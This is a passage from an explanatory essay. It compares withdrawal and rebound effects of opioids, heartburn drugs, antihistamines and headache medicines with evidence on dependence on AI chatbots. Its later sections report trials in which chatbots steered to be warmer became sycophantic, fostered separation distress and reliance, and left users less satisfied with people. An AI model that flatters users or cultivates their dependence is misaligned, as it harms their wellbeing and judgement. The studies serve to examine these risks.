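Pain interference measures how much pain disrupts daily life, on a scale from about 41 to 77, and the researchers considered a difference of 3.5 points important. After adjustment, the supported group scored half a point better than the other group. The plausible range ran from 1.9 points better to 0.9 points worse, so on average the programme did not change daily function by an important amount. Pain intensity and sleep did not differ significantly either.

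For many of these volunteers, then, the opioid was probably no longer helping much. This fits a 2022 US government review, cited by Sandhu and colleagues, which found that opioids may bring small benefits in chronic pain but work no better than other treatments. Judged by continuing benefit, these patients had little reason to stay on the drug, and many managed to stop once they had help.

The average could still hide harm to some of those who stopped. The programme led about 22 extra people in every 100 to stop. If the worst plausible result were true, an average worsening of 0.9 points, and all of it fell on those extra people, each would be about 4 points worse off, which is just enough to matter. The best estimate is an improvement, but the trial can't rule out harm of this size.

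Tapering carried risks even with support. Serious adverse events affected 8% of the supported group and 5% of the usual-care group. Sandhu and colleagues judged that four of the events in the supported group were possibly or probably related to the trial, including a suicide attempt by overdose. They found no difference in withdrawal symptoms between the groups, but they first measured these at four months, when any brief withdrawal during the steep early cuts would have been over.

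The figures for stopping may be somewhat high, because participants reported their own opioid use and more than a quarter gave no data on it at 12 months. If everyone with missing data was still taking opioids, 21% of the supported group and 5% of the usual-care group stopped. This is still a large difference, especially since only about half of those offered the programme attended at least the first group day and one individual session.

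Smaller trials also suggest that people can lower their opioid dose without having more pain. *Mindfulness-Oriented Recovery Enhancement vs Supportive Group Therapy for Co-occurring Opioid Misuse* (2022) enrolled 250 people with long-term pain who were misusing opioids. After nine months, 45% of the mindfulness group had stopped misusing opioids, compared with 24% of those in ordinary group therapy. The mindfulness group also had less pain, and 35% of them had halved their dose, compared with 16% of the others.

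I-WOTCH's researchers approached 20,900 people to find their 608 participants. Those who enrolled were probably keener to reduce their opioids than most patients, and perhaps less convinced that the drugs helped. Fox (2023), in *Multicomponent intervention to reduce opioid pain medication dosage may be effective*, warns doctors not to apply the results to patients who choose not to taper. At least half of the participants took less than 50 MME a day, too little to qualify for the American studies by Agnoli and Larochelle.

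The English patients in I-WOTCH had lower doses and far more support than the patients in those studies, as well as control over the decision, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from choice. Choice probably matters in its own right, though. Nichols, Abraham and colleagues (2023) interviewed participants and staff, and took their title, *'It was a joint plan we worked out together'*, from one of the interviews. A patient with a joint plan can pause the taper when the pain becomes too much, or decide to stay on the drug. Neither option is open to a patient whose health system has set a dose limit, or to someone whose AI companion disappears overnight.

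## Acid suppressants and headache medicines that bring symptoms back

Drugs can be hard to give up even if they don't calm people, as benzodiazepines do, or make them euphoric, as opioids can. For example, stopping heartburn tablets can cause heartburn, even in people who never had it before. Some headache medicines may cause more headaches while people are still taking them, although researchers disagree about how often this happens.

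### How acid rebound works

Proton-pump inhibitors (PPIs), such as omeprazole and esomeprazole, treat heartburn and ulcers by reducing stomach acid. *Proton-Pump Inhibitor Therapy Induces Acid-Related Symptoms in Healthy Volunteers After Withdrawal* (Reimer, Sondergaard and colleagues, 2009) reports that about 7% of Danes took one in 2006. Danish use had been growing mainly because people stayed on the drugs longer. Studies found that up to a third of those who started a PPI renewed the prescription without an obvious medical reason.

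The stomach normally regulates its own acid. A meal triggers the release of gastrin, a hormone that acts on enterochromaffin-like (ECL) cells in the stomach lining. These cells release histamine, which makes neighbouring cells secrete acid. Once the stomach is acidic enough, the acid shuts off gastrin release.

A PPI disables the pumps. With less acid in the stomach to restrain it, gastrin stays high. Over several weeks, the extra gastrin makes the ECL cells multiply, and they release more histamine. The extra histamine has little effect during treatment because the pumps are blocked. When the patient stops the drug, the pumps recover but the additional ECL cells remain, so the stomach produces more acid than it did before treatment.

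Researchers have measured this overshoot directly. *Rebound Acid Hypersecretion after Withdrawal of Long-Term Proton Pump Inhibitor (PPI) Treatment* (Namikawa and Björnsson, 2024) describes a Norwegian study of nine patients who took omeprazole for three months. Two weeks after they stopped, their stomachs could produce about 50% more acid than before treatment. In a British study, the rebound was larger in people whose acid the drug had suppressed more, as the explanation predicts. In another small study, of seven patients who had taken a PPI for more than a year, the rebound lasted more than eight weeks but less than 26.

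Some early researchers concluded that PPIs caused no rebound. According to *The Enterochromaffin-like [ECL] Cell*, they had measured acid too soon after the last dose, while the drug was still working.

### Heartburn in people who never had it

Extra acid does not always cause symptoms, and a patient who gets heartburn after stopping a PPI may simply have her old illness back. To rule out a returning illness, Reimer and colleagues recruited 120 healthy volunteers who had never been bothered by heartburn, acid regurgitation or indigestion. They randomly assigned half to take esomeprazole for eight weeks and then a placebo for four, and the other half to take a placebo for all 12 weeks. The volunteers filled in a weekly questionnaire about their stomachs.

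In the last four weeks, when everyone was on placebo, 44% of the esomeprazole group had at least one acid-related symptom strong enough to count as clinically relevant, compared with 15% of the placebo group. In the final week the figures were 21% and 2%.

These volunteers could not have relapsed, because they had no earlier illness. They also did not know when, or whether, their capsules had changed, so they had no particular reason to expect symptoms in week nine. People who pay close attention to their stomachs for three months may notice symptoms for that reason alone, which probably explains much of the 15% in the placebo group. But both groups did this, so the remaining difference must come from having taken the drug. ANTLER, the antidepressant trial, could not isolate withdrawal in this way because all its participants had been depressed before.

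The formula used earlier to separate antidepressant withdrawal from background symptoms gives (44 − 15)/(100 − 15), or about 34%. On that estimate, eight weeks of esomeprazole gave roughly one healthy person in three a symptom they would not otherwise have had. But the symptoms were mild to moderate, and the two groups' average scores differed only slightly. Reimer and colleagues also inferred the rebound from blood tests instead of measuring acid. In those tests, a marker of ECL cell activity was still raised after gastrin had returned to normal.

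Two other trials in healthy volunteers had conflicting results. A Swedish trial gave 48 people either pantoprazole, another PPI, or a placebo for four weeks. After stopping, 44% of the pantoprazole group developed indigestion, compared with 9% of the placebo group. In a British trial published in 2017, which Namikawa and Björnsson also summarise, gastrin rose during four weeks of esomeprazole but returned to normal within two or three days of stopping, and no rebound indigestion followed. That trial mainly tested a gastrin-blocking drug, which many of the volunteers also took, and it followed them for only two weeks after they stopped esomeprazole. Neither feature fully explains the result, since most of the symptoms in the earlier trials began within two weeks. The evidence for rebound is therefore mixed for four-week courses and stronger for courses of eight weeks or more, where acid measurements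 also support it.

### What happens to patients

Rebound is harder to show in people who already have acid reflux. *Problems Associated with Deprescribing of Proton Pump Inhibitors* describes a trial in patients whose inflamed gullets had healed after four or eight weeks on a PPI. Those who then switched to placebo did not develop worse heartburn than they had before treatment. This counts against a large rebound. But because their gullets had healed, their symptoms should have been milder when they stopped the PPI, so a moderate rebound could have worsened their heartburn without taking it past its original level.

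In three randomised trials that compared stopping a PPI with taking it daily, symptoms returned in 20% to 68% of those who stopped, according to *Approaches to Deprescribing Proton Pump Inhibitors in Clinical Practice*. In another trial, 73% of people who had taken a PPI for an average of five years failed to stop. Most of them had reflux symptoms to begin with, so many probably still needed the drug.

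Rebound is most likely to mislead people who never had an acid problem. Doctors often prescribe a PPI for vague stomach pain to see whether it helps. Suppose the pain has another cause and fades by itself after two months. The patient stops the tablets and a week later has real heartburn, perhaps for the first time. She restarts them, feels better and concludes, as Ruth did with her sleeping pill, that she needs them. The rebound would probably have passed if she had waited.

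A slow taper ought to help, but there is little evidence that it does. In one trial, people who tapered over three weeks were no less likely to restart than those who stopped at once. Since rebound can last more than eight weeks, three weeks was probably too short to test the idea. Explaining the rebound in advance looks more promising. In a British programme, nurses gave patients a 20-minute talk that covered how to cut down and what rebound was. They also supplied alginate, which forms a barrier against reflux. A year later, about 40% of 6,249 patients had stopped their PPI and another 35% had reduced it. There was no comparison group, so some patients might have stopped or cut down without the talk.

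### A warning after 29 years

The FDA approved cetirizine (Zyrtec), an antihistamine for hay fever and hives, in December 1995. In May 2025, the agency warned that some people develop severe itching when they stop taking it after long-term use (FDA, 2025). It had identified 209 cases between April 2017 and July 2023, including a few involving the closely related drug levocetirizine. Some people could not work or sleep normally, and three were hospitalized.

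These patients had not had the itching before they started the antihistamine, which suggests that it was not an allergy symptom returning once they stopped treating it. It typically began two days after the last tablet. Of 93 people who restarted the drug and then stopped again, 92 began itching again. That is a very consistent result, even though people who report a reaction to the FDA are not a random sample and these people knew when they had stopped. The FDA concluded that stopping the drug causes the itching, but nobody knows how.

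The reaction is rare. Americans bought more than 60 million packages of these drugs in 2022, and most people buy them without a prescription, so no doctor is monitoring them when they stop. Users submitted 87% of the reports themselves. The warning came years after the reports had accumulated. The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health website, notes that a July 2019 journal article described more than 100 cases from the FDA's own database.

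### When headache relief may cause headaches

People take PPIs on a schedule but take headache medicines when their head hurts. If the medicine also makes the next headache more likely, each tablet slightly increases the need for another. Doctors call the result medication-overuse headache. It affects more than 60 million people, according to Melchior, Carlsen and Jensen's *Medication-overuse headache* (2026).

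The diagnosis requires an existing headache disorder such as migraine, headaches on at least 15 days a month, and overuse of a headache medicine for more than three months. Overuse depends on how many days a month the person takes the medicine, not how many tablets they take each day. The threshold is ten or more days a month for triptans (drugs made specifically for migraine), ergotamines, opioids and combination painkillers, and 15 or more for simple painkillers such as paracetamol and ibuprofen.

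The proposed mechanism is that frequent attacks and frequent medication both make the brain's pain circuits more sensitive. Most of the detailed evidence comes from rodents. Continuous doses of sumatriptan, a triptan, increased a pain-signalling molecule called CGRP in the nerves that serve the head, and the animals began to react to light touch as if it hurt. Blocking CGRP reversed this. The drug also lowered the threshold for a wave of electrical brain activity linked to migraine. One study of people with medication-overuse headache found low pain thresholds that moved back towards normal after they stopped the medicine. This fits the theory, but it would also happen if the headaches had improved for another reason.

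Melchior and colleagues do not regard the condition as an addiction, since most people overuse the medicine in response to frequent or badly treated headaches. Some patients do behave in ways that resemble addiction. Rocha-Filho (2025) points out in *Calcitonin gene-related peptide monoclonal antibodies and medication-overuse headache* that others are so afraid of the next headache that they take a tablet before it starts.

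### Cause or consequence

Suppose a woman has migraine six days a month and takes a triptan each time. Her sleep gets worse, and her headaches rise to 16 days a month. If she still treats each one with a triptan, she meets every criterion for medication-overuse headache, although the triptan didn't cause the increase. Heavy use and frequent headaches will be correlated whichever causes the other, and the same might be true of heavy AI use and loneliness.

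Until 2006, doctors could confirm the diagnosis only if the headaches improved within two months of stopping the medicine. The current criteria have dropped this requirement, which lets doctors treat people sooner but means the diagnosis includes people like this woman.

In *Medication overuse headache*, Scher, Rizzoli and Loder (2017) argue that doctors should see frequent use of headache medicines mainly as a sign of poorly controlled headaches. Most studies of withdrawal had no control group, and many had high dropout rates. People also tend to seek help in an unusually bad month, so they would often improve without withdrawal. Scher and colleagues conclude that only a minority of people who overuse headache medicines benefit from stopping, and that withdrawal does more harm than doctors recognise.

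However, many patients improve after stopping and get worse again when they return to heavy use. Stronger evidence comes from people with occasional headaches who take a lot of painkillers for something else, such as back pain or arthritis. They can also develop the condition, even though headaches were not the reason they took so much medicine. They might still be unusually prone to headaches, but their cases suggest that the medicine is the cause in some people.

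### Treating the headache or removing the relief

The two explanations make different predictions about treatment. Suppose a patient takes a tablet on every headache day, and each day of use adds *k* headache days a month. If she would have *b* headache days without any tablets, her total is *h* = *b* + *kh*, which gives:

*h* = *b* / (1 − *k*)

With *b* = 8 and *k* = 0.5, she has 16 headache days, half of them caused by the tablets. With *b* = 16 and *k* = 0, she also has 16, but the tablets cause none of them. Now add a preventive medicine, taken daily to make attacks less frequent, which halves *b*:

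| Invented patient, headache days a month | Tablets cause half | Tablets cause none |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 16 | 16 |
| Stops the tablets | 8 | 16 |
| Takes a preventive and keeps the tablets | 8 | 8 |
| Does both | 4 | 8 |

Preventive treatment helps whether or not the tablets are causing some of the headaches. If they are, it helps more than one might expect, because people with fewer headaches also take fewer tablets. Stopping the tablets helps only if they were causing headaches.

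In *Comparison of 3 Treatment Strategies for Medication Overuse Headache*, Carlsen, Munksgaard and colleagues (2020) tested these three strategies in 120 patients at a Danish headache centre. Patients who began with withdrawal alone could add a preventive medicine after two months. The results cover the 102 patients who completed six months.

| Strategy | Fall in headache days a month | No longer had chronic headache | Counted as cured of medication-overuse headache |
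|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal and prevention | 12.3 | 74% | 97% |
| Prevention without withdrawal | 9.9 | 60% | 74% |
| Withdrawal first | 8.5 | 42% | 89% |

The differences in headache days, the main outcome, were not statistically significant, but with about 34 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real difference of two or three days. The cure rates make withdrawal look more effective than it was, because overuse is part of the definition of medication-overuse headache. Someone who stops taking the medicine no longer has it, even if her head hurts as often as before. The proportion who no longer had chronic headache is more informative, and withdrawal alone did worst on that measure. All three groups improved a lot, but there was no untreated group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

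MOTS (the Medication Overuse Treatment Strategy trial, published in 2022) was much larger. Its 720 American patients had chronic migraine and were overusing a headache medicine. All received a preventive medicine. Half also switched from the overused medicine to a different type, which they could take on no more than two days a week. The others kept taking the overused medicine as often as they liked. PCORI, the American research institute that funded the trial, reports that patients started with an average of 12.8 days of moderate or severe headache every four weeks. After 12 weeks, the average was 9.3 days for those who had switched and 9.1 for those who had not. The two groups did not differ in quality of life or disability either.

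The patients who switched took headache medicine on fewer days, and fewer of them were still overusing it. If overuse had been causing a large share of their headaches, they should have had fewer headaches. MOTS therefore looks more like the right-hand column of the invented example, but it did not test stopping completely. Rocha-Filho cites an earlier Danish trial of 72 patients, in which headache days fell more among those who gave up all headache medicines for two months than among those who limited them to two days a week. Rocha-Filho also argues that people who overuse medicines are a mixed group, some of whom do not have medication-overuse headache. An average over such a group could hide a real benefit of withdrawal for some.

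The question has become more pressing with newer preventives, several of which are antibodies that block CGRP, the molecule from the rodent studies. *Efficacy and safety of eptinezumab in adults with chronic migraine* (Schytz, Jensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of one of these antibodies in 608 people with both chronic migraine and medication-overuse headache. Everyone had a ten-minute talk about overuse and how to cut down, but nobody had to stop first. Over 12 weeks, migraine fell more with the antibody than with placebo. The trial did not compare the antibody with withdrawal, and several of the researchers work for the antibody's manufacturer, Lundbeck.

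Carvalho (2025), in *Calcitonin gene-related peptide monoclonal antibodies and medication overuse headache*, concludes that patients need not give up their painkillers before starting an antibody, since they take fewer as their migraines become rarer. Rocha-Filho replies that 40–65% of overusers given the drug in the antibody trials were still overusing afterwards. Both are partly right. The trials give little reason to make people endure withdrawal, with its nausea, anxiety and worse headaches, before offering them preventive treatment. But many people still take headache medicine very often after that treatment, and some of them would probably do better with less.

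Simple advice from a family doctor can help people cut down. In a Norwegian study, Melchior and colleagues report that patients who received such advice about medication-overuse headache reduced their painkiller use from 22 days a month to six. For most people, it therefore makes sense to start a preventive and explain at the same visit that the painkillers may be causing more headaches, then consider full withdrawal if the headaches continue. People who overuse opioids or barbiturates are an exception. They may need to withdraw in hospital, and the antibody trial excluded them.

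## Trials and follow-up studies of regular AI use

Randomised trials are the best way to tell whether AI use causes loneliness or follows from it, as they are with painkillers and headaches. In the past two years, several research groups have asked volunteers to talk to an AI system for a few minutes on most days, usually for three or four weeks. Others have followed people for a year without telling them what to use.

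Kirk and colleagues ran the trial that bears most directly on dependence, because they measured both liking and wanting as the weeks went by.

### Making a chatbot warmer or colder

A language model converts text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation to choose each next word. Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one friendly, personal reply and one formal, distant reply. They used these pairs to train a "steering vector", a fixed list of numbers. Adding it to the activations at one layer makes friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely. The researchers could also add half of it, so they could vary the chatbot's warmth much as a doctor varies a dose.

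They applied this to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at settings of −1, −0.5, 0 (the model's normal behavior), 0.5 and 1. Below, "warm" refers to the two positive settings and "cold" to the two negative ones. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, talked about themselves and showed an interest in the user.

Written instructions can also make a chatbot friendlier, but a user can undo them by asking it to behave differently. When the researchers simulated such requests, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of warmth, while the steered model hardly changed. However, steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with the user regardless of who was right. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% across a range of settings slightly wider than the trial's, so some of the apparent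 effects of warmth may be due to sycophancy.

The 2,028 British participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's setting, whether participants discussed personal and emotional subjects or debated British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most results. About 91% of those who started were still taking part on the last day. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions about a month later. Everyone in the main trial used some version of the chatbot, so its randomised comparisons are between kinds of AI and kinds of conversation and don't include a group without AI.

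### Falling appeal and rising sadness

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people gradually tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more than they had at first. Some loss of novelty is normal. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes an older study in which 118 people had seven short chats with a simpler chatbot, Mitsuku, over three weeks. They also found it less appealing over time, and did not come to see it as a friend.

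In Kirk's trial, however, wanting increased. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", a measure the researchers called separation distress. It was 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose by about 2 points a week across all versions. It rose faster with the warm ones, but according to the published figures, the weekly increase was less than one point larger for the average warm version than for the average cold one. Over the same month, participants felt less and less understood by the chatbot.

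At the end, people who had used a warm version also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. Emotional conversations had a similar, slightly larger effect. In the group that had only one conversation, neither warmth nor topic made a significant difference a month later.

Most of these effects peaked at the moderate setting of 0.5. At full strength the chatbot was less likeable and people became less attached to it, perhaps because its displays of emotion seemed false. Kirk and colleagues note that drugs differ in this respect, since a larger dose typically means more dependence. The peak is still a concern because ordinary assistants were already close to it. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the median 2025 model was about as warm as their own at a setting of 0.28, and models were getting warmer over time.

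A month of this did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) and another for social health (mainly loneliness and social contact). Emotional health differed between the warm and cold versions by no more than about a twentieth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ. For social health, the plausible effect ranged from almost none to a benefit of a tenth of a standard deviation.

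People who discussed their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy. They were no worse off than the single-conversation group, but the policy debaters were slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more useful. That is plausible, but the debaters may simply have benefited from an enjoyable daily task, and the comparison with the single-conversation group also has a weakness.

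### What the 23% means

Kirk and colleagues estimated two trend lines for each participant, because liking and wanting can move in opposite directions in some people without this showing in the averages. The liking line came from daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and the wanting line came from the Friday question about sadness. They sorted people by whether each line sloped up or down.

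| Share of participants | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers treat the 23% whose liking fell while their wanting rose as showing early signs of dependence. The "number needed to harm" for warmth was 23, meaning that one more person would develop this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or about 43 extra cases per 1,000 users. The number was 11, or about 91 extra cases per 1,000, for people who discussed emotions with a warm version compared with those who debated policy with a cold one.

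Working back from the published odds ratios implies that the pattern affected roughly 25% of people with a warm version and 21% of those with a cold one. In the second comparison, the shares were about 27% and 18%. So nearly one in five people who had spent a month debating policy with a cold chatbot also met the definition. It seems unlikely that many of them were becoming dependent on it.

The definition is loose because any slope counts, however slight. The method also estimates each person's slope partly from the group's average. Since average sadness was rising, someone whose own sadness had barely changed could easily count as rising. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. By then "finished this week" meant finished for good, and a paid study that 93% of participants said they had enjoyed was also ending. Because of these problems, the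 23% is not an estimate of how many people become dependent on AI. But the problems affected warm and cold groups alike, so they do not explain the gap of 43 or 91 cases per 1,000.

Kirk and colleagues also used lenient statistical tests. The tests were one-sided, which means they count only effects in the predicted direction and usually give half the p-value of a two-sided test. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.) The p-value for warmth alone was 0.025, which would be 0.05 in a two-sided test, the conventional limit for significance. The two-sided p-value for warmth and emotional conversation together would be about 0.004. This combined effect is larger and much better supported than the effect of warmth alone, and the combination is closer to how people use AI companions.

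Sadness at an ending may not measure wanting, since people can be sad when a holiday ends without wanting to book another. In the same survey, Kirk and colleagues also asked whether people wished they could talk to the AI about problems between the daily sessions, which is a better measure of wanting. They combined this with a question about acting on the AI's advice and called the result reliance. Reliance varied more with the subject of conversation than with the chatbot's warmth. It was almost 9 points higher for emotional subjects than for policy, but less than 3 points higher with the warm versions.

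As a test of behaviour, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down and let them stay on, without extra pay, to say goodbye to their AI. In the month-long trial, 44% did so, and they had been much sadder about the conversations ending than those who left at once. But the warm versions did not lead to more goodbyes on average than the cold ones, and some people may have said goodbye out of politeness rather than attachment.

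The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. This suggests that repeated use had an effect, but participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies. People willing to chat every weekday for a month may have been fonder of chatbots from the start. The same doubt applies to every claim that a month of use had a greater effect than a single conversation, including the claim about emotional health, but not to the comparisons between warm and cold versions or between topics.

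### After the last conversation

The month-long group answered its final questions in the same session as its last conversation. Kirk and colleagues report no later survey of these participants, so it is unclear how long their sadness lasted. Reimer and colleagues would have missed the rebound in their heartburn trial if they had ended it on the day of the last active capsule.

Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 Americans either to chat with Replika, a popular AI companion, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Four weeks after the task ended, they asked participants whether they had continued, and 65 people in each group replied. Of these, 14 chatbot users (22%) had continued at all, compared with 40 word-game players (62%). At the time of the follow-up, six people were still using the chatbot and 26 were still playing word games.

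Three weeks of daily use did not turn most participants into regular users of an AI companion. However, these volunteers had not sought one out, and Wordle was a demanding comparison because many people find it habit-forming. Participants could also keep using Replika, so the survey measured continued use rather than withdrawal. Testing for withdrawal requires taking AI away from regular users, as one abstinence trial has done.

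During the trial, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. After one and two weeks, its users felt more need for company and someone to talk to than the word-game players did, but the difference was gone by the third week. The questionnaire could not show whether this was a healthy desire for other people or a sign that the chatbot left some need unmet.

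### Do lonely people use AI more, or does AI make them lonelier?

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, partnered in the research. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to spend longer with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

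An early version of the paper reported that the voice versions made people less lonely and less dependent than text. That analysis compared people who spent equal time with the chatbot, which can mislead when the version affects how long people use it. Participants spent about six minutes a day with the expressive voice and a little over four with text. Someone who typed for six minutes was therefore unusually keen, and perhaps unusually lonely, while someone who spoke for six minutes was average, so comparing them could make the voice look beneficial even if it had no effect.

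The link between heavy use and poor outcomes has a similar problem, because a bad month may itself lead a participant to talk to the chatbot for longer. Fang and colleagues also had no group without AI, so they could not tell whether small overall falls in loneliness and socialising came from the chatbot or the time of year.

The randomised result is also limited because people used the chatbot for just over five minutes a day on average. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed a survey of 467 people who already used AI socially, and these people averaged about 5.5 hours a week, roughly nine times as much. A few very heavy users probably raise that average, but a trial of five minutes a day cannot rule out harm from an hour of use a day.

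People who already use AI companions may also respond differently. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed 110 such people as they talked once a week to a chatbot with no particular character. From the third week, participants began to see the chatbot much as they saw their own companion. Most of Fang's participants had never used a companion chatbot, so they had no such relationship to carry over.

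Longer studies can include heavier users, but they must give up random assignment. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and followed up about a year later. Only 439 (37%) replied the second time, and 108 of those had stopped using the service. People who had used it most intensively at the start were the most likely to have continued, and by the second survey they also used chatbots more for company and told the chatbots more about themselves.

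Users who remained closely engaged with chatbots tended to have lower well-being, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to less time with other people in person. The evidence for this displacement is weak. The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so they cannot show which came first. Someone who has fallen out with her friends will see less of them, feel worse and perhaps talk to a chatbot more. The indirect effects were also tiny, at about 0.02 of a standard deviation. Nearly two-thirds of the original users were missing, and either the happiest or the unhappiest may have dropped out.

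More frequent surveys can at least show the order in which changes happen. Folk and Dunn (2026) repeatedly surveyed adults in four English-speaking countries for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of four surveys over a year, and 979 answered all of them. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months.

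People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey used chatbots more by the next, and people whose chatbot use had increased tended to feel more isolated by the following survey. If both effects are real, they form a loop like the one suspected in medication-overuse headache.

The first half of the loop has stronger support because it also appeared when Folk and Dunn used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, while the second half did not. They measured isolation with a single question, and they urge caution because the analysis was exploratory. Even a clear order in time would not show that chatbot use caused the isolation. A man whose marriage is slowly failing might begin confiding in a chatbot in spring and feel much more isolated by autumn, although the chatbot had caused none of it. Folk and Dunn asked about events such as breakups and found that these did not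 lead to more chatbot use, which makes this explanation somewhat less likely, but a marriage can go wrong for years before anything happens that a survey would record.

Loneliness very probably leads some people to AI. It is still uncertain whether AI then makes them lonelier, and whether vulnerable people suffer most, as is commonly believed. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions. But these people also have the most reason to be unhappy already, so AI may not be the cause. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, participants with poorer mental health or more loneliness did not report larger effects on their social lives, but there were only 31 of them.

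### Flattery and other people

AI might also make people enjoy human company less without reducing how much time they spend in it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, using different versions of the same OpenAI model. The sycophantic version agreed with users and supported their reasoning. The neutral one offered several perspectives, and a second pass removed any flattering phrases from its replies.

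The finding about effort comes from an experiment in which 592 people had a single conversation about a personal problem with one of the two AI versions, then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected it to take more effort to make this person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small, at about a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants only imagined the human conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real one would have felt harder.

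In a longer trial of 1,364 people, one group used no AI for the study and the others had 12 conversations with a chatbot over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version. They spent no less time with other people. They also felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, and Ibrahim and colleagues think this narrower gap accounts for much of the drop in satisfaction. The researchers also tested whether a chatbot that always takes users' side makes them think worse of the people they quarrel with, which could also explain the drop. They found no sign of this after one conversation in a further experiment with 1,099 people.

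The study compared a flattering AI with a neutral one, so it cannot show whether flattery lowered people's satisfaction or neutral conversations raised it. The researchers also chose situations in which someone was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship, which made a difference more likely. Still, the result did not depend on the strength of people's social networks, so it was not limited to isolated people.

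Participants in Ibrahim's trial felt more understood by the AI as the weeks passed, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations, while those in Kirk's trial felt less understood. The models, questions and subjects all differed, so either result may be specific to its trial. Until someone repeats Kirk's design with a newer model, the evidence that liking and wanting separate comes from that one experiment.

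Shi and colleagues asked the same 981 participants as Fang whom they would choose to talk to. Among those assigned personal conversations, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3% over the month, and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences barely changed among those assigned impersonal topics. The topic therefore affected whom participants said they would turn to, though it had no clear effect on how lonely they were. These stated preferences may not match behaviour, and using the AI for five minutes a day left participants plenty of time to see their friends.

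People also tend to choose flattering chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot for a few minutes each. Just over half wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to. Kirk's trial suggests that such first impressions are a poor guide to what people will prefer later, because much of a warm chatbot's advantage disappears within a month. A company that trains its models on ratings of single conversations will therefore tend to make them warmer than its long-term users would like.

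### Evidence of benefit

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues ran experiments on whether AI companions relieve loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises their finding that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or journaling, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. The relief recurred each day for a week but did not build up over the week.

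Temporary relief is useful, as it is with a painkiller, but it matters whether the relief continues with repeated use, and a week is too short to tell. Kirk and colleagues found that warm versions of the AI improved people's mood slightly more than cold ones did immediately after a conversation, but the improvement shrank by about 2 points out of 100 over the month. This looks a little like tolerance, though boredom would have the same effect.

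The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a longer trial that was less favourable to chatbots. University students either interacted with a supportive chatbot, interacted with a randomly chosen student, or wrote in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those paired with a student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. De Freitas objects that the student pairs had first met face to face, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. These are fair criticisms of the comparison with a student, but they do less to explain why the chatbot did no better than a journal, which has no memory and can't reply.

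Chatbots designed to improve mental health have better results than general ones. In a six-week trial that De Freitas helped to run, college students with a wellness app felt better, were less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without it. Kirk and colleagues distinguish their own chatbot from AI trained for therapy, and cite a 2025 trial by Heinz and colleagues in which adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder used a treatment chatbot for four weeks. Their symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. In both trials the comparison group knew it was getting nothing, which usually makes a treatment look better than it is. But these results are a good reason not to treat all emotionally supportive AI as one product, and a chatbot that teaches someone to manage her anxiety might leave her needing it less.

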